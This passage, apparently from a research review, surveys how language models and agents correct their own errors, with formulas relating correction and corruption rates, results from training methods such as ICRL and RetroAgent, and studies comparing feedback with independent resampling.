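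Kang and colleagues also counted only the checks that followed a complete answer. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee and colleagues labelled the steps in 1,260 reasoning traces from five models, three of them reasoning models. Checks on intermediate steps averaged 19.1 per trace, compared with 6.1 for checks on a final answer. When a model explicitly corrected a step, the new version was more likely to be right than the old one and more likely to lead to a correct final answer.

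These results are compatible because the last comparison covers only the checks that led to a correction. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) counts rechecks during reasoning and finds that most of these also confirm earlier results. It proposes checking selectively, where past experience suggests that errors are likely. Together, the studies suggest that most checks change nothing, but the ones that do are usually worthwhile.

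Checks on intermediate steps could also explain part of the improvement in first answers. If a model fixes a mistake before it reaches its first candidate, Kang and colleagues' method counts the correction as part of the first try. Two other papers support a link between checking and solving. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) reports that learning to verify steps greatly helped very small models learn to solve problems. It also proves that checking raises accuracy if verification errors stay within certain bounds, so the checker need not be strong. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that models trained to judge their own solutions recovered better from early errors in their reasoning and used fewer tokens.

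### ICRL: learning from a critique without needing it

An agent can also learn from attempts in which a critic helped it succeed, but it will later have to work without the critic.

Let q be the task, c the critique, y the agent's revised attempt and π the agent's policy. The agent samples the revision from π(y | q, c), but without a critic it must sample from π(y | q). If developers train the agent on successful revisions with the critique still in the prompt, they reinforce its ability to succeed when it has a critique. Deleting the critique from the prompt doesn't fix this, because the training update would then treat the revision as if the agent had produced it without the critique.

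Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ICRL*, remove the critique from the prompt and adjust the influence of each token y_t in the revision by the ratio

w_t = π(y_t | q, y_{<t}) / π(y_t | q, c, y_{<t})

where y_{<t} is the text before that token. Suppose a critique tells a shopping agent to select the blue version of a shirt. If the agent chooses "blue" with probability 0.90 when it has the critique and 0.03 when it doesn't, w_t is about 0.03, so the token barely affects training. A token with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.72 gets a weight of 0.90. The method also caps large weights to keep training stable.

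One method uses the same model as both solver and critic, with a different prompt for each role. The critic receives a reward of 1 when the next attempt succeeds, and otherwise a reward equal to the change in the solver's score. The method compares outputs only within each role, because the solver's and critic's rewards measure different things.

The table gives average scores for agents working without a critique. The agent tasks are ALFWorld, WebShop and four sets of factual questions that require search. Critique-GRPO also trains with critiques, but its critic doesn't improve during training.

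| Training method | Agent tasks, Qwen3-4B | Agent tasks, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.2 | 52.8 | 68.3 |
| Critique-GRPO | 55.9 | 56.6 | 73.3 |
| ICRL | 57.0 | 57.8 | 75.3 |

Training with critiques helped much more than ICRL's particular refinements, which added 1 to 2 points over Critique-GRPO. Removing the ratio lowered ICRL's average across all its tasks from 69.8 to 67.8, a modest effect in the direction the theory predicts.

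The ratio gives the least weight to the tokens that depended most on the critique, even though those may contain what the agent needed to learn. But the average weight rose during training, which suggests that the agent gradually learned to produce more of the corrections by itself.

The critic remained useful after training. On ALFWorld, it raised the agent's success rate from 90.5% to 95.0% with critiques averaging 57 tokens. With Qwen3-32B, a much larger model, as the critic, the agent reached 94.5%, but the critiques averaged 527 tokens. Training is slow when hard tasks need several rounds of critique, so the researchers allowed at most two rounds.

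### Choosing better actions or learning from lessons

Two methods from March 2026 treat written reflection differently. Agentic Critical Training rewards the agent for choosing a better action and lets it write its own explanation. RetroAgent has the agent assess each attempt and uses the assessment both as a reward and as a source of lessons.

In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) start with recordings of experts completing tasks. At each step, they sample an alternative action from the untrained agent and discard it if it matches the expert's. The agent then sees both actions in random order, reasons about them and chooses one. It receives a reward of 1 for choosing the expert's action and usually 0.1 for another valid action, and it loses 0.5 if its answer has the wrong format. The reward does not depend on the reasoning. After this training, the agent learns to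 imitate the expert actions and can then be trained on the tasks with ordinary reinforcement learning. Once deployed, it acts directly, without comparing pairs of actions.

Early Experience, an earlier method, also starts from expert and alternative actions. It runs both, has a model write a reflection on why the expert's action was better, and trains the agent to reproduce the reflection and the expert action. The results below are for Qwen3-8B. Scores for ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, are out of 100, and the other columns show success rates in percent.

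| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of expert actions | 85.7 | 28.0 | 21.9 |
| Early Experience | 86.4 | 30.9 | 22.8 |
| Critical training, then imitation | 89.8 | 32.0 | 32.9 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 94.3 | 39.5 | 30.5 |
| Critical training, imitation, then reinforcement learning | 96.2 | 42.8 | 34.6 |

Extra training time doesn't explain the gains, because all three scores fell when the researchers replaced critical training with a second period of ordinary reinforcement learning. But part of the benefit came from the pairs of actions. Training on the same pairs with DPO, a simpler method that makes preferred answers more likely, reached 41.4% on WebShop and 33.6 on ScienceWorld.

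The method assumes that expert actions are better on average than the agent's alternatives. That is plausible when the agent is weak, but some alternatives will be just as good. If an agent can search two drawers in either order, the training still treats only the expert's order as correct.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, don't need expert recordings. After each attempt, the agent estimates the share of subtasks it completed, φ, predicts whether the attempt succeeded and writes a lesson. It receives the environment's reward for success plus

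R_int = max(0, φ − Φ)

where Φ is the best average success rate the agent has reached so far on that task. Suppose Φ is 0.4 and a shopping agent finds the right product but fails to buy it. If the agent estimates that it completed 0.7 of the task, it earns 0.3 despite failing. As the agent improves, Φ rises, so the same partial progress stops earning a reward.

The lessons go into a memory, and the agent reads some of them in half of its training attempts. Each stored lesson gets the score

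S = α × s + (1 − α) × (u + √(ln N / n))

Here, s measures how closely the lesson's original task resembles the current one, and u is a running average of success after the agent has used the lesson. N is the number of times the agent has retrieved any lesson, n is the count for this one, and α sets the balance between similarity and usefulness. The square root term raises the score of lessons the agent has seldom tried. On WebShop, choosing lessons by similarity alone lowered success from 74.7% to 70.1%, while the full formula raised it to 78.6%.

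In one version, examples in the prompt guide the agent's reflection. In the other, reinforcement learning also trains the agent to predict whether it succeeded. The table shows success rates in percent for Qwen-2.5-7B on tasks that include MineSweeper and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | MineSweeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.3 | 66.9 | 11.2 | 39.3 |
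| RetroAgent, prompted reflection | 91.7 | 78.9 | 32.6 | 47.9 |
| RetroAgent, trained reflection | 95.6 | 82.3 | 38.3 | 48.2 |

About half of the WebShop gain came from a change in how the algorithm adds up rewards over an attempt, which raised GRPO from 66.9% to 74.7% without reflection. The agent also absorbed much of the lessons' content. The version with trained reflection still succeeded 77.1% of the time on its first attempt without access to the memory.

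The WebShop scores of the two methods aren't comparable, because the base models and training set-ups differ. The choice between them depends largely on whether developers have good expert recordings, which suit Agentic Critical Training, or tasks that an agent can repeat many times with a reliable signal of success, which suit RetroAgent.

### The need for reliable rewards

All these methods need a way to tell better attempts from worse ones. SCoRe uses reference answers, RLEF uses tests, ICRL and RetroAgent use the task's own success signal, and Agentic Critical Training uses expert actions. Critics of the approach can fairly object that it still depends on outside feedback, only at an earlier stage. A wrong reward can also do lasting harm, because it changes the model's weights.

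One reply is that the reward is needed only during training. A model trained with SCoRe on one set of programming exercises with tests then corrected its answers to another set without seeing test results. RLEF's larger model improved from 75.0% to 80.4% on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval that it hadn't trained on, although it still received test results there. Training Qwen3-8B to choose actions in household tasks also raised its score on difficult science questions, though only from 51.5% to 53.4%.

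RetroAgent offers some evidence that an agent can supply part of the reward itself. When Zhang and colleagues based a bonus reward on the agent's own estimate of its progress, success on WebShop reached 79.7%, compared with 75.0% when they based it on the outcome reported by the environment. Each figure varied by about 3 points between runs, so the difference is only suggestive. Both versions kept the environment's reward for success, so the experiment doesn't show that self-assessment can replace it.

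The agent's assessments also needed outside correction. When the agent was prompted to reflect, its assessments became steadily less accurate as it got better at the task. Training the agent to reflect prevented this decline, because it was rewarded when its prediction matched the result from the environment. Removing that reward lowered success on WebShop from 82.3% to 75.8%.

The experiments cover mathematics, code, games, simulated shopping and factual questions, all of which a program can score. They provide little evidence about training agents to correct an essay or a business strategy.

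## Can a model find its own errors without outside help?

When a model reviews its answers without outside help, it may correct some wrong ones and spoil some right ones, so its accuracy can rise or fall. Many studies reported only the accuracy before and after review. The same net change can come from a review that alters few answers or one that alters many, so the dispute is easier to follow when corrections and new errors are counted separately.

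### Why review gets riskier as accuracy rises

The formula that Vasudev and colleagues used for critics also applies to unaided review. Here p is the share of answers that are right before the review, where theirs was the failure rate, so

change in accuracy = (1 − p)c − pγ

As Reitich notes in *Correction and Corruption* (2026), this is an exact accounting identity. It holds for any set of answers that the same rule scores before and after. Review breaks even when the two terms are equal, which gives

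c / γ = p / (1 − p)

| Accuracy before review (p) | Ratio c/γ needed to break even | Highest tolerable γ if c is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 30% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 10% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 3.3% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 1.6% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.3% |

At 95% accuracy, a model gives nineteen right answers for every wrong one. A review that changes more than 1/19 (about 5.3%) of the right answers to wrong ones therefore lowers accuracy, even if it corrects every wrong answer.

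The same review can therefore help a weak model and harm a strong one. *BiVerify* (2026), which combines forward and backward verification of mathematical answers, corrected 261 of 647 wrong answers (about 40%) and changed only 22 of 543 right answers to wrong ones (about 4%). That raised accuracy from 46% to 66%. If those rates stayed the same, corrections and new errors would balance for a model that started at 91% accuracy, and the method would lower the accuracy of a model that started at 95% by almost 2 points.

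### What happens over several rounds

Methods such as Self-Refine review an answer more than once. Let A_t be the accuracy after t rounds, with A_0 = p, and suppose that c and γ are the same in every round. Then

A_{t+1} = (1 − γ)A_t + c(1 − A_t) = c + (1 − c − γ)A_t

Accuracy stops changing when A_{t+1} = A_t. Solving for that value gives the limit

A* = c / (c + γ)

Subtracting A* from both sides of the first equation shows how accuracy approaches it:

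A_t − A* = (1 − c − γ)^t × (p − A*)

Each round multiplies the distance to the limit by 1 − c − γ. The starting accuracy affects how far the score has to move but not the limit it approaches.

The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of a hypothetical model at two corruption rates. The model starts at 90% and corrects 30% of its wrong answers in each round.

| Rounds of review | γ = 5% | γ = 1% |
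|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| 1 | 88.5 | 92.1 |
| 2 | 87.5 | 93.5 |
| 3 | 86.9 | 94.5 |
| 5 | 86.2 | 95.7 |
| Limit | 85.7 | 96.8 |

For the same rate of fixing mistakes, review is harmful if the model spoils one right answer in 20 and useful if it spoils one in 100. Review breaks even when p = A*, so if the rates stay constant and the first round does harm, later rounds will do more.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this result in different notation:

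Acc_t = Upp − α^t × (Upp − Acc_0)

Upp is the limit A*, and α is 1 − c − γ. The paper calls 1 − γ the "confidence level" and c the "critique score". The researchers measured both rates in a single round, used them to predict the accuracy of the next rounds, and compared the prediction with five actual rounds. The curves matched well for the combinations of eight models and eight datasets that they tested. The researchers also chose Llama3-8B's first answers to set its starting accuracy to values from 0% to 100%, and it converged on the same final accuracy each time.

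They conclude that the theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", since review can't take a model's accuracy past its limit. The algebra doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because it allows a limit anywhere between 0 and 100%. The limits were modest for the models and prompts they tested. With the prompt "Are you sure?", Llama3-8B's limit on the school mathematics set GSM8K was below its starting accuracy, so review lowered its accuracy. A different prompt or a better model can have a different limit.

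### When the rates change between rounds

Assuming constant rates is convenient, and when Yang and colleagues tested this on Llama3-8B, both rates stayed nearly constant. Their procedure favoured this result because the model saw only its latest answer in each round. An agent's prompt usually also includes its earlier attempts and comments, which can change its next judgement.

Rates can also change because the easy mistakes are fixed first. Suppose a review has a 60% chance of fixing half of a model's wrong answers and no chance of fixing the other half. In the first round, c is 30%. The answers that remain wrong are mostly ones the review cannot fix, so c drops to 17% in the second round, even though the model has not changed. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a study of repeated program repair with GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, found that recovery depended overwhelmingly on the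 task, which suggests that this effect matters in practice.

The corruption rate may also change as the loop continues. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models became steadily worse at recognising the right answers still in the loop, although their reviews fixed more answers than they broke overall.

Rates from one set of problems may not carry over to another. Reitich had one model solve arithmetic problems after reading another model's solution, then used the rates from some problems to predict accuracy on others. The predictions were off by an average of 0.8 points when both sets had the same mix of difficulty levels, and by 7.1 points when the second set contained only one level. Measuring the rates separately for each level reduced the 7.1-point error to 3.8 points.

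### The 2023 test of GPT-4

The best-known evidence against unaided self-correction comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper. The researchers prompted a model to answer a question, then to review its answer, and then to answer the question again with the review in its context.

GPT-4 first answered 191 of 200 GSM8K problems correctly. After one unaided review it had 183 right, and after a second it had 178. In another version of the test, an oracle label ended the process as soon as an answer was right, so the model revised only wrong answers, and its score rose to 195.

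The totals don't show how many answers changed in each direction, but Reitich works out the possible ranges. GPT-4 started with only nine wrong answers, so the first unaided review fixed between zero and nine and made between eight and seventeen correct answers wrong. In the version with labels, γ was zero by design, so the gain of four means GPT-4 fixed exactly four of its nine mistakes.

GPT-4 could therefore fix some errors once it knew where they were. If it had fixed the same four without that help, spoiling more than four of its 191 right answers, or about 2%, would have lowered its overall score. A review can therefore be fairly selective and still reduce accuracy.

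Other models did worse. Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to 36.5% after two rounds of review. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one. Huang and colleagues think the wrong options often looked relevant enough that asking the model to reconsider pushed it towards another choice. More generally, they argue that a review prompt adds no information about the problem and can draw the model away from its best answer.

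The size of the loss depended on the prompt's wording. When the prompt asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify its answer and explain, its GSM8K score fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one problem out of 200. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) reports gains for every model it tested, using neutral prompts and a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. Huang and colleagues had also used a temperature of zero for GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, and a prompt that said the answer could be correct or incorrect. But that prompt also asked for "any serious problems", and according to the 2024 paper, such phrases push a model towards finding fault.

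All these models are now obsolete, so the result is best read as a finding about past models. It remains useful because it showed how much the apparent gains from self-correction had depended on the oracle label.

### Why earlier studies had found gains

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* to explain why some papers reported clear gains from self-correction and others reported losses. They found several faults in how researchers had set up the tests.

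Some experiments, including Reflexion's on HotPotQA, used oracle labels to decide when to retry, which sets γ to zero. A deployed agent that already had such labels would seldom need the review.

Other experiments started from poor first answers. Kamoi and colleagues say a fair test must start with the best answer the model can give using everything the reviewer will have. If the review prompt explains the task better than the original prompt, the second answer may improve just because the model has better instructions. Likewise, a system that searches the web only when revising could have searched before it answered.

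In one of Self-Refine's tasks, writing a sentence that includes a list of required concepts, the refinement step had fuller instructions than the first prompt. Refinement raised ChatGPT's coverage of the concepts to 67%. When Huang and colleagues moved the fuller instructions into the first prompt, coverage reached 81.8% without any refinement. Applying Self-Refine to those sentences lowered coverage to 75.1%.

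Another fault was the lack of strong comparisons. Review takes several calls to the model, which could instead be used to generate independent answers and take a majority vote. Huang and colleagues compared voting with a debate among copies of ChatGPT that criticised each other's answers. With nine responses each, debate solved 83.0% of GSM8K problems and voting solved 88.2%.

After these exclusions, Kamoi and colleagues found no study up to May 2024 that showed reliable gains from prompting alone on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks whose answers split into parts that a model can check one at a time. If a question asks for ten cities in a region, the model can check each city separately, which is much easier than judging the whole list. They also accepted the evidence for reliable outside feedback and for large-scale training. SCoRe, which appeared shortly after their survey, is an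 example of such training.

### Results on newer models

Later models differ in whether reviewing their own answers helps. Liu and Meng (2026) tested repeated unaided review in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, using two sets of mathematics problems and one set of multi-step reasoning questions. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, while o4-mini did not change. GPT-5 was among the models that lost accuracy, so a newer or stronger model doesn't necessarily review its work more reliably.

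In their data, review helped models with corruption rates below about 0.5% and harmed those with higher rates. The identity shows why this boundary is so low. A model that is right 95% of the time and fixes 10% of its mistakes breaks even at γ = 0.53%. On harder problems, where it is right less often, the same model could break even at a higher corruption rate.

Liu and Meng also changed the review prompt to put verification first. GPT-4o-mini's corruption rate fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. A 2% corruption rate can remove at most 2 points in one round, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds. With no corruption left, a gain of only 0.2 points means the model was fixing almost nothing. Liu and Meng infer that a prompt can prevent harm but that real improvement probably requires training, which fits SCoRe's results.

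Strong models may gain less from self-correction because their remaining mistakes are harder to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2025) found that GPT-3.5, with 66% accuracy on a set of mathematics problems, corrected 26.8% of its errors unaided, while a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy corrected 16.7%. At these rates, GPT-3.5 would break even if it spoiled almost 14% of its right answers, but the DeepSeek model would break even at only about 1%. The DeepSeek correction rate is based on roughly 30 errors, so the gap between the two models' rates is uncertain.

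Li's results also show that noticing an error and fixing it are separate abilities. A Claude model flagged only 10% of its errors but corrected 29% when asked to revise, so it must have fixed many without identifying them. Every model did worse when given hints about where the error was.

In some recent studies, models have improved their accuracy by reviewing their own answers. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, on 9,888 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy rose from 71.6% to 73.9% on the second try. The model was weak at detecting its errors, but at a starting accuracy of 71.6%, review helps as long as the share of wrong answers it corrects is more than about two and a half times the share of right answers it makes wrong.

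Mathematics competitions are a harder test of self-judgement. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, GPT-5.4-mini wrote eight solutions to each of 86 problems from AIME, an American contest, and then chose one for each problem. At least one solution was right for 54.7% of the problems, but the model chose a right one for 41.9%. It achieved 36% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought, and Gemini-3.5-flash achieved 43%.

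Reasoning models complicate these comparisons because they check their work before giving a first answer, so a further review can catch only the errors that remain. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie et al. found that extra self-correction methods could improve accuracy in general, but did little for reasoning models and took a lot of time.

### Why models abandon right answers

In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a model changes its answer. They asked several models 3,270 yes-or-no questions and followed each answer with "Are you sure? Think and answer again."

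Because these questions have only two possible answers, changing a wrong answer always makes it right, so c is the share of wrong answers that the model changed. The values of c in the table are calculated from the published accuracies and corruption rates using the identity.

| Model | Right answers changed (γ) | Wrong answers changed (c) | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.8% | about 68% | −20.4 points |
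| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.0% | about 52% | −12.1 points |
| o1-preview | 13.2% | about 37% | −4.9 points |
| GPT-4o | 11.3% | about 29% | −4.9 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.9% | about 23% | −1.6 points |

The five models in the table changed their wrong answers more often than their right ones, so each had some ability to find its own errors. Llama-3.1-8B had only a slight ability, because it changed most of its answers whether they were right or wrong. The older Llama-2-7B showed none, since it changed 26.5% of its right answers and only about 20% of its wrong ones. DeepSeek-R1 was almost three times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, but about 80% of its answers were right, so it needed a ratio near four to change as many wrong answers as right ones.

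To see where the reversals came from, Zhang and colleagues decoded the answer each layer of the Llama models favoured. The favoured answer changed from layer to layer more often after "Are you sure?" than during the first response. In Llama-3-8B, the pattern closely resembled the one produced by "You are wrong", so the model had apparently learned to treat "Are you sure?" as a denial.

For the commercial models, the researchers removed pieces of the prompt and measured how the probability of the answer changed. When a model overturned a right answer, the review prompt tended to have more influence than the question. They therefore tried repeating the question after the review prompt, and GPT-4o's loss shrank from 4.9 points to 0.5. Its corruption rate fell from 11.3% to 6.0%, while c, by the same calculation, stayed at about 29%, so the model abandoned fewer right answers and still corrected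 wrong ones about as often.

Training worked even better. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on ten examples in which it kept a correct answer reduced γ to zero, and reviewing its answers then raised accuracy by 4.1 points. But these results date from before mid-February 2025. Zhang and colleagues tried a few questions on a later version of GPT-4o and saw fewer reversals.

### Errors that models fix only in other people's text

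A model may also miss an error because the error appears in its own output. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, isolated this effect by putting the same mistake in two places. In one condition it stood in the user's message. In the other, Tsui inserted it into the model's own response and let the model continue writing. Let P_own and P_user be the shares of cases in which the model went on to reach the right answer. The blind spot is

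1 − P_own / P_user

A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in a user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own text has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Lack of knowledge can't explain the difference, since the content was identical in both cases.

Tsui traces this blind spot to training data. In common collections of example conversations, the typical response contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that signal a change of mind, while responses written by reasoning models contain dozens. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 responses that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Without any training, adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

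These numbers overstate how much a model can gain from reviewing real work, because an inserted error is often one the model would not have made. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as someone else's. The models then caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. This is a lower bound on the share they could have caught, but it suggests that a blind spot for their own text accounts for a small part of the problem.

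The benchmark also contains only wrong answers, so it measures how often a model corrects errors but not how often it changes right answers to wrong ones. Adding "Wait" after a right answer might cause the model to change that too. A developer would have to measure γ before using the trick.

### What is different for agents

Most of this evidence comes from short questions with one right answer. An agent's work differs in ways that cut in both directions.

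An agent often starts from a lower success rate, which makes review less risky. If it completes half of its tasks, review helps whenever c exceeds γ. But the relevant success rate depends on whether the agent reviews whole attempts or single steps. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, each step is right 99% of the time, and any wrong step ruins the result. The agent then succeeds about 60% of the time. Reviewing the finished attempt helps only if c is more than 1.5 times γ, while reviewing every step helps only if c is more than 99 times γ. Real agents can often recover from a bad step, so the difference is smaller in practice, but frequent self-review still gives them far more chances to spoil correct work.

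An agent can perform much worse after reviewing its own work, as Zhang and colleagues found in a test using the household game ALFWorld. GPT-4o first completed 47 of 134 tasks. It then reviewed its attempts without learning whether they had succeeded, tried again, and completed 19. It failed 36 tasks that it had completed before and completed only 8 that it had previously failed. In some second attempts, it used its moves to repeat thoughts instead of acting. In another, it tried to pick up two pillows at once to save time, which the game doesn't allow.

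Chance accounts for part of this, since an agent that succeeds 35% of the time will often fail a task on the second try regardless of any review in between. But if the second attempts had been unrelated to the first, the total should have stayed near 47, so the reviews themselves made the results worse, at least with the models of early 2025. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on yes-or-no questions barely helped here, leaving a loss of 20.2 points.

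In a less extreme case, Reitich asked Llama 3.2, a small model, to revise 357 programs it had written that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them (7.8%). If a coding agent got 90% of its programs right and then broke 7.8% of those in revision, it would have to fix 70% of its faulty programs to keep its success rate from falling. When Llama 3.2 was also given material written by a second model, it broke 100 programs, so extra context does not always make revision safer.

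Agents also rarely work without outside information. *When to Intervene?* (2026) describes a web agent that clicked the address bar when it meant to select the departure field of a flight search. It typed "SEA", recognised the problem one step later and eventually reopened the airline's page. The paper calls this self-recovery because nobody helped. But the agent could see the state of the browser, so the episode doesn't show that it could have found the mistake by rereading its plan.

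When an agent's reasoning contains an error that no observation contradicts, whether the agent rejects it can depend on where the text appears. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) found that agents explicitly rejected a wrong claim more often when it appeared under an external role than when the same words appeared in their own thoughts. Telling agents to distrust themselves while leaving the claim in their thoughts did not have this effect. Agents often reached the right answer without naming the error. To prompt more corrections, a harness could pass an agent's claims back to it as outside text, provided the gain outweighs any new false alarms.

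For now, the sensible default is to keep the original output unless the review identifies a specific fault that the agent can confirm. If the agent cannot confirm faults, a trial like the one Vasudev and colleagues recommend for critics can show whether to switch the review off.

### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive test would use current agents on tasks whose results a hidden program can score reliably. It would save each finished attempt, together with the state of the environment, and continue from identical copies under different conditions:

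- The agent submits the attempt unchanged.
- The agent reviews and revises it without any new observation.
- The agent starts afresh with the same amount of computation and chooses between the two results.
- The agent learns only whether the attempt was right, and revises it if it was wrong.

The fresh start shows whether reviewing an attempt works better than trying again. The last condition separates finding errors from fixing them. If agents improve a lot when they learn that an attempt failed, but not when they review it unaided, their main difficulty is finding errors. If they improve in neither case, better self-criticism alone won't help them.

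Researchers would have to choose the review prompt before the test, give the first attempt the same instructions as the review, and report all four counts of right and wrong outputs before and after the review. The tasks should range from ones the agent usually fails to ones it nearly always completes, because the identity predicts opposite results for the hardest and easiest tasks.

The samples would also need to be large. Huang and colleagues had only nine wrong answers. With 1,000 tasks and 95% accuracy, only 50 attempts are wrong, so a measured correction rate of 20% has a standard error of almost 6 points. When the corruption rate is near 1%, that is too imprecise to tell whether a review helps or harms.

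## Do agents use what the feedback says?

An agent that does better after a critique may have used the content of the critique, or it may only have benefited from another attempt. To tell which, researchers have to compare attempts made after a critique with further attempts made without one. An agent can also receive a correct critique and leave its next attempt unchanged. To test whether agents use correct feedback, researchers have to give them feedback known to be right and observe how they respond.

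### The equal-cost control

Suppose a model solves a problem in 40% of its attempts, and a perfect checker picks out any correct answer. The chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.4)³ = 0.784

An agent with a 40% chance of success on each independent attempt would succeed 78% of the time within three attempts, without any feedback. If it receives a critique after each failure and still reaches only 78%, the critiques have contributed nothing, although a paper could truthfully report a rise from 40% to 78%. If writing a critique takes as much computation as writing an answer, three attempts with two critiques take as much as five independent attempts, which would succeed 92% of the time. The fair control is therefore a set of independent attempts with the same total computation and the same checker. Where no checker exists, the control is a majority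 vote among the attempts.

Researchers have to run this control because calculating its result from the average success rate can mislead. A model that always solves 40% of the problems and never solves the rest also averages 40%, but it gains nothing from repetition. Most real problem sets lie in between.

Recent papers still report gains over a single attempt. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, returned execution errors to seven models for up to five attempts, and every model's pass rate rose. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) reports substantial gains on 32 problems chosen because the tested models failed them most often. Some of those failures were probably due to chance, so new attempts without feedback would have raised the scores too. These gains show that a loop with tests works, but not how much the error messages contributed.

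### Repairing a program or writing a new one

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala et al., 2023) compares self-repair with independent sampling. In self-repair, a model explains why its program failed and writes a new version. The model first wrote n independent programs. For each one that failed its tests, it wrote r explanations, each with a repaired program. The control was a set of n + n × r independent programs, the maximum number that self-repair could produce.

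GPT-4 gained little from repairing its programs on APPS, a set of programming puzzles. With ten initial programs and one repair of each, its pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs. With two initial programs and ten repairs of each, it was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh programs. Writing more initial programs helped more than repairing the same few many times, presumably because a larger set is more likely to include one that is nearly right.

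Repair let GPT-3.5 solve up to 34% more of the competition-level problems in APPS, in relative terms, but brought only marginal gains on the benchmark as a whole. Olausson and colleagues also found that when a model is more likely to repair a program, it tends to be more likely to solve the problem from scratch, which makes it hard to predict which approach will work better.

The weak point in self-repair was the model's explanation of what was wrong with its program. When a stronger model wrote the explanations for a weaker one, repair outperformed both fresh programs and ordinary self-repair at every budget. In a small study, the share of repairs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6% when human programmers explained the faults in GPT-4's programs. A critique can therefore help more than another attempt when it contains an insight the model lacks, though this comparison leaves out the cost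 of the programmers' time.

These models are no longer current, and later results are mixed. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) tested very small code models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, on 290 cases in which none of the initial programs had passed. None of the tested kinds of feedback beat blind resampling with the same output budget. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did benefit from feedback in Python experiments by Yen and colleagues, where even being told only that an attempt had failed helped it more than making independent attempts. The RLEF and Caddie results showed that training also makes a difference.

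### How much detail a sound verifier needs to give

Stechly and colleagues varied the feedback GPT-4 received, while the same sound verifier checked every answer. GPT-4 had up to 15 attempts at each of 100 problems in four domains. After a failure, the prompt included every earlier attempt and either a bare verdict, the first error or all the errors. In another condition, GPT-4 received the original prompt again, with no history or feedback. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

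| Domain | One attempt | Bare verdict | First error | All errors | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 (reach 24 by arithmetic) | 5 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocks World | 40 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Blocks World, disguised names | 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

In graph colouring and the disguised puzzle, the content of the feedback made no clear difference. With 100 problems per domain, gaps of a few points could easily be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from having many guesses and a checker that recognised the right one. Without the checker, choosing the most common of 15 answers was barely more accurate than making a single attempt.

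Comparing equal numbers of attempts also favours the feedback conditions, because each new prompt repeats all the earlier attempts. Over 15 rounds, the model processes 105 repeated attempts in total, while fresh sampling repeats none. The column for 25 attempts partly allows for this difference, and fresh sampling scored highest there in every domain except ordinary Blocks World.

That exception deserves more attention than Stechly and colleagues gave it. When the feedback named the first faulty action, GPT-4 scored 87%, 19 points higher than with the same number of fresh attempts and 27 points higher than when it was told only whether its answer was correct. The same kind of message didn't help in the disguised version, which has the same structure and verifier. A plausible explanation is that GPT-4 could use a message about an impossible action only when it had some grasp of the actions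 involved.

Accurate observations can still give an agent little help in choosing its next action. In a March 2026 experiment described in Alchemic Technology's *AI Agents Can't Plan*, Göbel and colleagues gave a model 180 seconds for each of 102 Blocks World problems. In one condition, the model took one action at a time, saw the resulting state and could start over. In the other, it wrote a complete plan and tried again if the plan failed. The step-by-step agent solved 66.7% of the problems and retrying complete plans solved 63.7%, a difference of three problems, but the step-by-step agent used 5.7 times as many tokens per solved problem. On the hardest problems, with 80 to 90 blocks, it solved 20%, compared with 50% for retrying complete plans.

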